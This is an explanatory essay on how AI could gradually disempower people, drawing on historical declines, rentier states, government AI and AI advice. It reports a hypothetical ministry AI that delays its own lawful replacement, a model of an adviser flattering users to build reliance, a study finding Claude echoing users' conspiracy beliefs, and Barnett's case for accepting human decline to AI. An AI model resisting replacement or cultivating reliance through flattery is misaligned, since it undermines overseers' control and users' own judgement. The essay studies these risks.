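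The model may explain why many families missed their chance, but their number is easy to exaggerate, since some aristocrats owned coal mines, docks or land in growing cities. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Their dilution was much slower than the one Beren Millidge expects AI to bring. The timing also suggests that cheap grain and taxation hurt them at least as much as the rise of industry did.

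How members of the class fared on average is unsettled. As Duvenaud understands it, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. Another replied that people notice the families that survived and forget the much larger landowning class that disappeared. The Grosvenor family, which owned large parts of central London, is still among the richest in Britain, but many smaller landowners sold their estates after the First World War. The aristocracy never regained its political power, although most hereditary lords kept their seats in Parliament until 1999.

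### The monarchy

The British monarchy kept almost all its powers on paper. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, and the monarch still appoints the prime minister. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834.

Medieval English kings led armies and settled disputes between powerful lords, who could remove a king they found intolerable. As wars became more expensive, kings needed taxes that only Parliament could grant, and eventually they could not govern without its support. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's lands in return for £800,000 a year. Later monarchs lived in great comfort on money from Parliament, while ministers made decisions in their name.

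Kulveit used the monarchy to show how formal control can outlast effective control, giving the example of customs officers who still collect taxes for the king. One commenter objected that kings had not lost their power smoothly. Parliament's side defeated Charles I in a civil war and executed him in 1649. James II defied Parliament and lost his throne in 1688, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. On this view, British kings gave up the rest of their power because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. The AI equivalent would be for AI systems to seize a few countries violently and the others to surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. The commenter accepted that persuasion also played a part, because most of the best writers were commoners and some rulers came to believe their arguments.

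This objection is largely right about how Parliament became more powerful than the king. It applies less to the following 150 years, when ministers gradually took over the king's remaining decisions without having to fight him, though a king who tried to take them back would have known the risks. The monarchy is therefore good evidence that formal control can survive for centuries without effective control, but it does little to show that people lose effective control without any threat of force.

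The cause was also nearly the opposite of that in gradual disempowerment. Kings lost power because they needed money from people who used that need as leverage, whereas people would lose power to AI because nobody needs anything from them.

### Can a peaceful decline be acceptable?

Matthew Barnett used the decline of the aristocracy as an example to defend a peaceful human decline. In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, pointed out that economic growth often reduces some group's relative power. Most people do not regret the aristocracy's decline. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing. Most other people ended up better off.

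Barnett thinks the same could be true of AI. People and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trade. The AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, he sees no good reason to put human interests first whatever the consequences, and he compares AI systems to children who grow up and pursue their own goals. A longer version of the argument, posted under Millidge's essay, adds that aristocrats did not act as a single class. Many profited individually from industry, and they gradually came to care more about other people's welfare than about keeping their class in power.

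The forum user Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade if machines could do nearly everything better. He also suspected that people who had lost power in general would have lost it in the legal system too. Barnett answered that people would still have land, businesses and investments, and that the law already protects each individual from the rest of society, which could easily rob or kill them. Turner still doubted that any law could bind AI systems far more capable than people, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat.

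Barnett's comparison with individuals today shows that the weak can be safe among the strong, but it leaves out why the law protects the weak. Most people support laws against theft because they could be victims themselves. AI systems would have the same reason to support laws protecting them from one another, but those laws would not have to cover people. English landowners enclosed the commons without weakening their own property rights, through a procedure that counted votes by the value of land and recognised only some of the villagers' rights.

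Barnett's example is also one of the most favourable he could have chosen, as a comparison with the other groups shows.

| Group | What others needed it for | What replaced it | Main period of decline | What it kept in law | How its members fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | Fighting and administration | Conscripts and salaried officials | Under 10 years | Bonds | Leaders prospered, many others became poor |
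| Handloom weavers | Weaving cotton | Power looms | About 30 years | Their looms and the freedom to work | Most became very poor |
| Commoners | Consent to enclosure, if they owned land | Approval by the largest landowners | A few years in each parish | Land they could prove a right to | Disputed, but many lost out |
| Aristocracy | Land, local government and military command | Imported grain, industrial wealth and elected officials | About 70 years | Land and titles | Many stayed rich, some lost their estates |
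| Monarchy | War, justice and government | Ministers with Parliament's support | About 150 years | Most formal powers | Very comfortable |

None of the groups recovered its old position. The aristocrats and monarchs lived well afterwards because they had a great deal of property and their decline was slow enough to adapt to. The weavers had little except a skill that was losing its value. Most working people today also depend mainly on their wages, so they resemble the weavers much more than the aristocrats. A peaceful decline can be benign for people who keep enough property and can defend it, but the aristocracy's experience doesn't show that most people would be in that position.

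The moral part of Barnett's argument raises a separate difficulty. The aristocracy's decline was easy to accept because far more people gained than lost. If all of humanity declined, nobody would gain unless AI systems can be better or worse off, and we do not know whether they can. One commenter replied to the longer version of the argument that people who resolve to value whoever takes over will approve of any takeover. The commenter expected AI systems to care about themselves but was not sure they would care about us.

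In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud proposed leaving the question to future people. If humanity stays in control and decides that some kind of AI civilisation would be wonderful, it can create one. Competition will determine what comes next if humanity loses control, and he expects it to favour beings that grow for the sake of growing. He also thinks it would be very strange if the best possible future required existing people to die or suffer.

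Wiblin objected that some things might be good whether or not people approve of them, and that the preferences of conscious machines might also count. In either case, a future that no person had chosen could still be good. Duvenaud agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely. His proposal has the practical advantage that people who keep control can change their minds later, which they may not be able to do once they give it up. But it doesn't fully answer Barnett, because making AI systems wait for human permission could also do serious harm if they already have interests that matter.

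### How much these cases can tell us about AI

In all five cases, the groups that took over were human. They needed food, clean water and a safe place to live, so they had some reason to preserve the conditions that everyone else depended on. They could also marry into the families they displaced, as when aristocrats who were short of money married into industrial and American banking families. An AI system would not need food or clean water, and it could not join a family in the same way. Its owners would still have these needs and could still marry into other families, which matters a great deal if people still own and control AI.

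The displaced could also do other work, even if it paid badly. Samurai became teachers, and weavers' children found jobs in factories and on the railways. Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work were essential to the rise in British wages after 1850. In Restrepo's model, AI can also do any new work that the economy needs. If that model is right, people would probably find it harder to recover their leverage than they did in the past.

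In other ways, historical precedent may make the outlook for workers displaced by AI seem worse than it is. Britain in 1820 was poor by modern standards and denied most weavers the vote. The weavers' poverty was partly a political choice, and different laws might have shared the gains from cheaper cloth much earlier. A rich democracy could afford to support displaced workers far more generously, and most of them could vote for that support. An economy that AI had made many times larger could afford even more.

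Five cases are also very few, and they are not independent. Four come from Britain, where the same landowners enclosed the commons, dominated the Parliament that refused to help the weavers, and later lost power themselves. People discuss these groups in connection with AI because the groups declined. Groups that lost their economic role but kept their influence receive much less attention, although they would be a better test of whether losing an economic role leads to losing influence.

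Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, faced the same cheap grain as Britain's aristocrats. Germany introduced tariffs on imported grain in 1879, and the Junkers remained very powerful in the government and the army until Germany's defeat in 1918. Germany became one of the world's leading industrial powers during those four decades, even if Millidge is right that countries where aristocrats stayed in control mostly failed to industrialise fully and fell behind. A group can therefore keep political power long after its economic position weakens, at least if it still has enough influence over the government to obtain protection in time.

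## What states do when they need their citizens less

The Junkers won their tariffs from a government that still relied on their families for army officers and senior officials. Ordinary citizens have similar leverage over their governments because they pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this leverage by taking over all three roles. The idea that rights depend on being needed is much older than AI, and researchers have tested parts of it.

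### Taxes

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. A king could seize a merchant's silver once, but to raise money every year he needed merchants to keep trading and not hide their wealth. Many would cooperate only if they had some say in how he spent the money. Assemblies that could refuse a tax gained influence this way, as Parliament did over English kings.

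History alone can't show that taxes caused these demands, because rulers who taxed more also differed in other ways. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested the idea with an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched its first city-wide property tax campaign and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. They went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house wall and asked for payment on the spot. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

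Weigel then recorded who came to public meetings with officials or left an evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of 31%, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. The effect did not appear to fade. At the meetings, many people said they would pay in future only if the government provided better services. One asked why they should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods.

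Because the government chose the neighbourhoods at random, we can be fairly confident that the campaign caused the extra participation, but the reason is less certain. People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had registered but not paid, which suggests that many were bargaining with money they could still withhold. They may also have concluded that a government that could find their house was worth petitioning. The experiment supports only part of Tilly's theory, since it doesn't show that the government gave in to the demands. It also shows only what happens when a government starts collecting a tax. People who are used to having a say might keep demanding one after the tax has gone.

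### States that live on oil

Oil producers are the closest example of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' money. In *The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi described states that live on rents such as oil income. Foreigners pay the rent, it goes straight to the state, and only a few people are involved in producing it. Luciani contrasted states that have to tax a productive economy with states that mainly hand out money. Rentier theorists reversed the slogan "no taxation without representation," arguing that citizens who aren't taxed don't get political representation.

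Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth were associated with less democracy. He considered three explanations. Governments might use the money to keep taxes low and buy support, they might spend it on security forces, or oil-based growth might not bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually lead people to demand democracy.

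Ross's finding was a correlation, and the causation could have run the other way. He measured reliance on oil by dividing a country's fuel exports by its GDP, so a country could look reliant on oil because bad government had ruined its other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. In some of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

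Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data provide very little evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

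Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. The gap was fivefold when Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for an oil producer from $100 to $500 per person. The effect remained when they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that this is a general rule. Since the early 1980s, Indonesia and oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Smith and Waldner argue that any resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small monarchies distort the comparison. Oil helped these monarchies survive as independent states, while larger neighbours absorbed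 similar principalities without oil. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse.

None of these studies is an experiment, and most of the dispute is about whether dictatorships become democracies. For rich countries, the argument about AI requires a different claim, that an established democracy would take rights away once it no longer depended on its taxpayers.

The history of oil suggests that it matters who gets the money. If AI companies kept most of their profits, as oil companies once did, the government would still need to bargain for revenue, but with the companies instead of its citizens.

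### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory of the rentier state to AI. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will get no return on investing in people, so they will stop paying for education, wages and welfare. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine expect this share to rise as machines replace people who pay income tax, until public finances look more like those of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

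Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and its offices, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI removes both reasons to invest in people. They also argue that a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents always want human teachers.

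The comparison with oil is imperfect. In Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rent, whereas an AI company may earn much of its income from customers at home, and a government that taxes the company would want those customers to stay prosperous. The government would have less reason to want this if automated companies sold mostly to one another. Many countries also have no large AI company to tax. They could lose wage taxes without gaining any rents, which would leave them poor as well as less dependent on their workers.

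Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by how much rulers feared a revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he came to power in 1970, and he built schools and hospitals partly to win people over. He didn't need their taxes, but the threat of being overthrown gave them leverage. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They add that a ruler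 who makes concessions out of fear can return to repression later.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It discovered a major oil field in 1969, and its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Its people still have one of the world's highest standards of living and a strong democracy. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it already had a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press to control the oil money when it arrived.

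Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic states did not. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but it applies less to a study of many.

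Norway is also a weak test because its government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it still needs most Norwegians to work and pay tax. Its success shows that a good democracy can handle large oil revenues, but we don't know how Norway would treat its people if it needed nothing from them.

### Soldiers, police and the threat of revolt

In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, the Russian capital, fired on protesters. The next day, many soldiers mutinied and joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Governments have to worry about the people who carry their weapons because soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a ruler also can't badly mistreat the part of the population that soldiers come from.

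Even without AI, some governments have reduced their reliance on their own citizens for policing. Bahrain has long recruited police officers from Pakistan and other countries, who are less likely to have relatives among protesters. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could reduce that reliance for any government able to afford them. The leverage soldiers have now would pass to the much smaller number of people who control or maintain the machines.

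The threat of revolt may also explain why people have the vote, a theory the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In a simplified version, suppose a revolt would be worth 30 a year to the poor, after its costs. The rich could offer them 40 a year not to revolt. But the poor can organise a revolt in only about one year in five, perhaps after a bad harvest, and the rich would stop paying in the other four. The offer is therefore worth only 8 a year on average, and the poor would do better to revolt. With the vote, the poor could secure the 40 every year, so the rich extend it to make their promise believable.

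More generally, the rich have a reason to extend the vote when

*qT* < *R* < *T*,

where *R* is what a revolt is worth to the poor each year, *T* is what they could obtain each year by voting, and *q* is the share of years in which they could revolt. If machines can defeat any revolt, *R* falls to zero and the rich don't need to offer anything.

This theory explains why people without the vote might never get it, but it doesn't show that people who have the vote would lose it, because it works only if the rich can't easily take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work allows for coups by elites who find democracy too expensive. A population that could no longer revolt or strike would be less able to deter a coup.

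In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck tested whether unrest contributed to electoral reform in England. In 1830, farm labourers began smashing the threshing machines that were taking their winter work, in the Swing riots. The following year, voters chose the parliament that would decide on electoral reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that supporters of reform won more seats where more riots had occurred nearby. They estimate that the reformers would not have won their majority without the riots.

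This is weaker evidence of cause than the Kananga experiment because the riots did not break out at random. Aidt and Franck did, however, use the way the unrest spread to help isolate its effect. The labourers gained little. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent about 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

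The need for large armies may have had a similar effect. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful, and states reduced them. The study supports the claim that technology changes how many soldiers a state wants. Its main evidence concerns the size of armies, so it can't establish that soldiers gained rights because armies grew.

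The end of conscription is a rough test of what happens when states need their citizens less. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain had called up its last conscripts in 1960, also without taking anyone's vote away. Citizens can therefore keep a right after the original reason for it has gone, at least while the state still needs them as workers and taxpayers.

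### Officials who apply the law

In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries who thought this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever their real value. Parliament wrote the law but needed ordinary people to apply it, and they could soften it without holding political office.

People who enforce the law can also use their discretion cruelly. Juries in the American South regularly acquitted white men who had murdered black people, and a machine that applied the law consistently would have been fairer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated administration could bring less corruption and better services, but they worry that a government could then pass laws that too few people would be willing to enforce.

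Another concern is that AI systems could write and interpret the law. Laws could then become so complicated that people couldn't follow them without help from AI. A citizen might keep the right to appeal a decision but have no practical way of telling whether it was wrong.

### People who neither work nor fight

Rich democracies protect many people they don't need. Someone with a severe disability may never work or join the army, but can still vote, receive support and take the government to court. These protections exist partly because citizens with more leverage also want them. Any worker might become disabled in an accident, and most disabled people have relatives who vote.

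Nazi Germany showed how vulnerable such people can be when a government rejects the norm that protects them. In 1940 and 1941 it gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes, after portraying them as a burden on workers. Hitler halted the gassing in August 1941, after relatives protested and the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings in a sermon, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means. The patients had no leverage, but their families and churches had some, because the government wanted public support during the war.

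Foreign aid is better evidence of what norms can achieve by themselves. The recipients don't vote, work or pay taxes in the countries that help them. In 2024 the main donor governments gave 0.33% of their combined national income, and some of that served their own strategic aims. That share couldn't fund today's pensions. But if AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same share would equal a third of today's output.

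Both explanations seem partly right. Norms can protect people when protecting them takes little sacrifice, and people with leverage help defend those without it when it takes more. AI might greatly reduce the sacrifice while also removing the defenders' leverage, a combination no past society has experienced.

### Did democracy come from states needing people?

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states had treated people well for the past two or three hundred years because the states needed them. He said freedom and private property were the best way to make a country grow, so competition pushed governments towards them. He gave the example of Prussia, which he said began educating its people in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers, even though the elites had not wanted an educated population. He attributed this account to the political scientist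 Allan Dafoe, and suggested that competition could undo democracy just as it had helped to create it.

A state that needs educated soldiers or workers can train them without giving them political power. Prussia expanded schooling in the eighteenth century, but its parliamentary elections gave rich voters far more weight than poor ones until 1918. China has educated a huge industrial workforce without becoming a democracy.

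People gain leverage from being needed only if they can withhold what others need. Otherwise, being needed can even make them less free. After the Black Death made workers scarce in fourteenth-century Europe, serfdom declined in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land more tightly. American planters depended on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them.

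People have also gained the vote when the state needed little from them. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when fewer than one in five people could read, very few paid income tax and the army was made up of volunteers. In Switzerland, where men had to do military service and women did not, men voted in 1971 to let women take part in federal elections. Ideas about equality mattered in both countries, although India's leaders had also just led a mass movement against British rule.

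On this evidence, governments' need for their citizens is a better explanation for public education and health programs than for the right to vote. Duvenaud's claim is therefore too strong as a history of democracy. It could still be right about the future, because the power of norms to protect the vote has not been tested in a country whose government could do without almost everyone.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that Britain would become autocratic just because AI had replaced its workers, since people would still want democracy. Duvenaud agreed that any decline would be gradual. He expects governments to face more protest from people who have lost their jobs, and to have less need to let people move around freely. He thinks this need helped shorten Canada's COVID-19 lockdowns.

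He also pointed to the Canadian truckers who blocked central Ottawa in 2022 over a vaccination rule, and said that nobody will have a big truck to protest with in future. But even people whom the economy needs can have less leverage than they think. Those truckers had trucks and jobs, yet police used emergency powers to clear them after about three weeks, and the rule stayed in force for months.

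### Whom would government AI serve?

Suppose an AI system runs a country's interior ministry. The president orders it to postpone an election, which the law does not allow. A year later, parliament passes a law to replace the system with a simpler one. What happens in each case depends on what the system prioritizes.

| What the system puts first | President's unlawful order to postpone the election | Parliament's lawful decision to replace the system |
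|---|---|---|
| The president's instructions | Carries it out | Complies only if the president agrees |
| The law | Refuses | Complies |
| The ministry's own interests | Complies if the ministry would benefit | Argues against it and delays |

Leaders have reasons to prefer a system that obeys them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials under firm control would not build their own power bases or challenge an order on principle. Such obedience would also make it easier to seize power. Duvenaud observes that if someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to find out whether it's true. With an army of robots, whether he had taken power might depend on who held the administrator's password.

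O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for the government. This would protect the election in the example, but it would protect people less well from a leader who could change the law. In March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, under intimidation but largely through the official procedure. A system that followed the letter of the law might have obeyed him from then on. The protection would also depend on who interpreted the law, particularly if courts relied on AI systems supplied by the same government.

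A ministry could end up with AI systems that serve its own interests without anyone asking for them. Suppose it tests two systems for handling complaints. One reduces complaints by correcting mistakes, the other by making the complaint form harder to find. If the ministry measures only the number of complaints, the second system looks just as good and costs less. After many such choices, the ministry's systems might be very good at protecting it from the public. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states could become self-serving in this way.

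Duvenaud thinks whether a government needs its citizens matters more than who is formally in charge. He would be much more afraid of a human government that didn't need people than of a machine government that did. This underestimates the value of having people in office. Voters can replace a minister who ignores them, and a minister has friends and children who live under the same laws. But if an AI system serves the ministry's interests and its advice is too complex to check, replacing the minister may change very little.

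Citizens would have AI systems too, which might help them organise. But governments decide what those systems may legally do. Almost everyone agrees that AI systems shouldn't help people build bombs. Duvenaud expects governments to restrict help with very effective protests as well, leaving officials with the full versions and everyone else with weaker ones.

### Why office-holders might not correct it

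Ministers would have good reason to notice if they were losing control, because the power they lost would be their own. Duvenaud expects many of them to campaign on keeping people in charge, then find that they can't do so without falling behind other countries. Voters would replace them with someone who made the same promise. Ministers would also look more competent if they used AI advice than if they rejected it, so its use could spread even among politicians who worried about where it would lead.

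*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers another explanation. Governments respond to visible crises first, and each crisis takes money and experts away from slower problems. Suppose a ministry has 200 analysts who can check the forecasts of its AI systems, and each crisis permanently removes 5% of those who remain. If it needs at least 100 to check them properly, it can no longer do so after the fourteenth crisis. It could train new analysts, but the money would have to come from a budget also needed for the next emergency, and AI would look cheaper.

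In Sahoo's simulation, the government passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving attention for serious long-term problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about any government, so they aren't a forecast. The mechanism is plausible, but governments sometimes protect slow work from emergencies, as when they give central banks or auditors independent budgets.

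Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how such a failure can happen and how people can still correct it. From 2015, the government used simple software to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months without work, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Officials had previously checked such cases with employers, but under the scheme people had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

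Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but the scheme needed fewer staff and was expected to recover large sums, and it continued until 2019. By then the government had demanded money from about 433,000 people. The government stopped the scheme after legal aid lawyers brought test cases for people who had received the demands, and it later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. Most of the victims had little leverage. They depended on lawyers and journalists who could understand the calculation, and on a court that the government would obey.

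## Dependence on AI for advice, company and culture

Robodebt ended because some people could still work out independently that the government's calculations were wrong. Suppose a legal aid lawyer who handles such cases starts using an AI system. She checks its calculations at first, but stops after a few hundred correct answers. She could easily start checking again soon afterwards, but after some years she may have forgotten how to do the calculation and would need training first. AI systems may also come to write and select most of the news, films and conversation that shape her idea of what a government owes its citizens, and she might then see no need to check.

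Relying on unchecked AI advice, losing skills and adopting AI-made culture are separate processes that can each weaken human influence. Researchers have measured AI's effects on how individuals use advice and on their skills, but the argument about culture is still mostly theoretical.

### How an adviser gains influence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how people might stop overruling an AI system that can only talk, even though their freedom to ignore it makes it seem safe. For example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

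In the model, reliance (*ε*) is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

*ε*′ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user.

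In Oberman's numerical example, building reliance immediately lowers the approval the adviser receives by 0.1 but, with a new user, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. If the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, it needs 15 later rounds to make up the loss. It therefore does best by always giving the most helpful answer in a session of 15 rounds, but does better to start by building reliance in a session of 16. With no limit on the session, it would build reliance for 64 messages, until the person followed about 47% of its advice. The advice in this example always favours an easy task over one the person values more, so the person would end up doing the easy task almost half the time.

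A safety test before an AI adviser's launch could confirm that no single message has much influence on a new user, but it would miss the reliance that grows afterwards. An outside limit on the adviser's influence would protect the user's remaining control. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance, but wouldn't protect a user who trusted it from the start. Neither measure would undo the effects of past advice, and both would make a good adviser less useful.

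The model uses illustrative numbers to show what could happen. It leaves out drivers who take a suggested turn as a sign of traffic ahead and choose their own route around it. It also leaves out skill loss and changes in what people want, which could make the problem worse. The officials who set the limit on influence might themselves rely on AI advice.

### What people ask AI to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this kind of dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

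Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

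Taking advice is not disempowering in itself, and patients often have good reason to follow their doctors' advice. Transcripts also rarely show what a person values. The researchers therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using AI models to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe".

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
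| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was much more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases.

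In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed emphatically with what users already thought, including that they were the victims of a conspiracy. Other users asked it to judge their partners or to write personal messages, which they apparently sent word for word. Some regretted sending them and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is consistent with Oberman's assumption that reliance increases approval, but doesn't prove it. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, but below average when they had acted in ways they regretted. This may be because people object to bad influence when they notice it, and it is hard to notice that your own beliefs are false.

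Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from around June 2025, but their share stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from new Claude models released shortly beforehand, users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who left ratings.

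They also warn that their findings cover one company's assistant and that their AI raters made mistakes. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because each conversation was analysed alone and users who regret something may never return to say so. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know whether advice from friends, who also take sides in break-ups, distorts people's judgement more or less often than Claude's.

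### Losing the skill to check

Forgetting a skill doesn't always make people less powerful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more if people need the skill to recognise when AI is wrong, or to take over when it fails.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, but in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

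The study was not randomised, and the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. The study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but four centres are too few to establish how common the problem is, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), gives stronger evidence about learning a new skill. Students given an ordinary chatbot for maths practice did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

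How people use AI affects what they learn. Schools and employers can still influence what people learn, unless they stop teaching a skill because they expect AI to replace it.

### Persuasion and companionship

AI systems can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to a professional canvasser increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI by about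 21 pence.

AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were bad at telling them apart.

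Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

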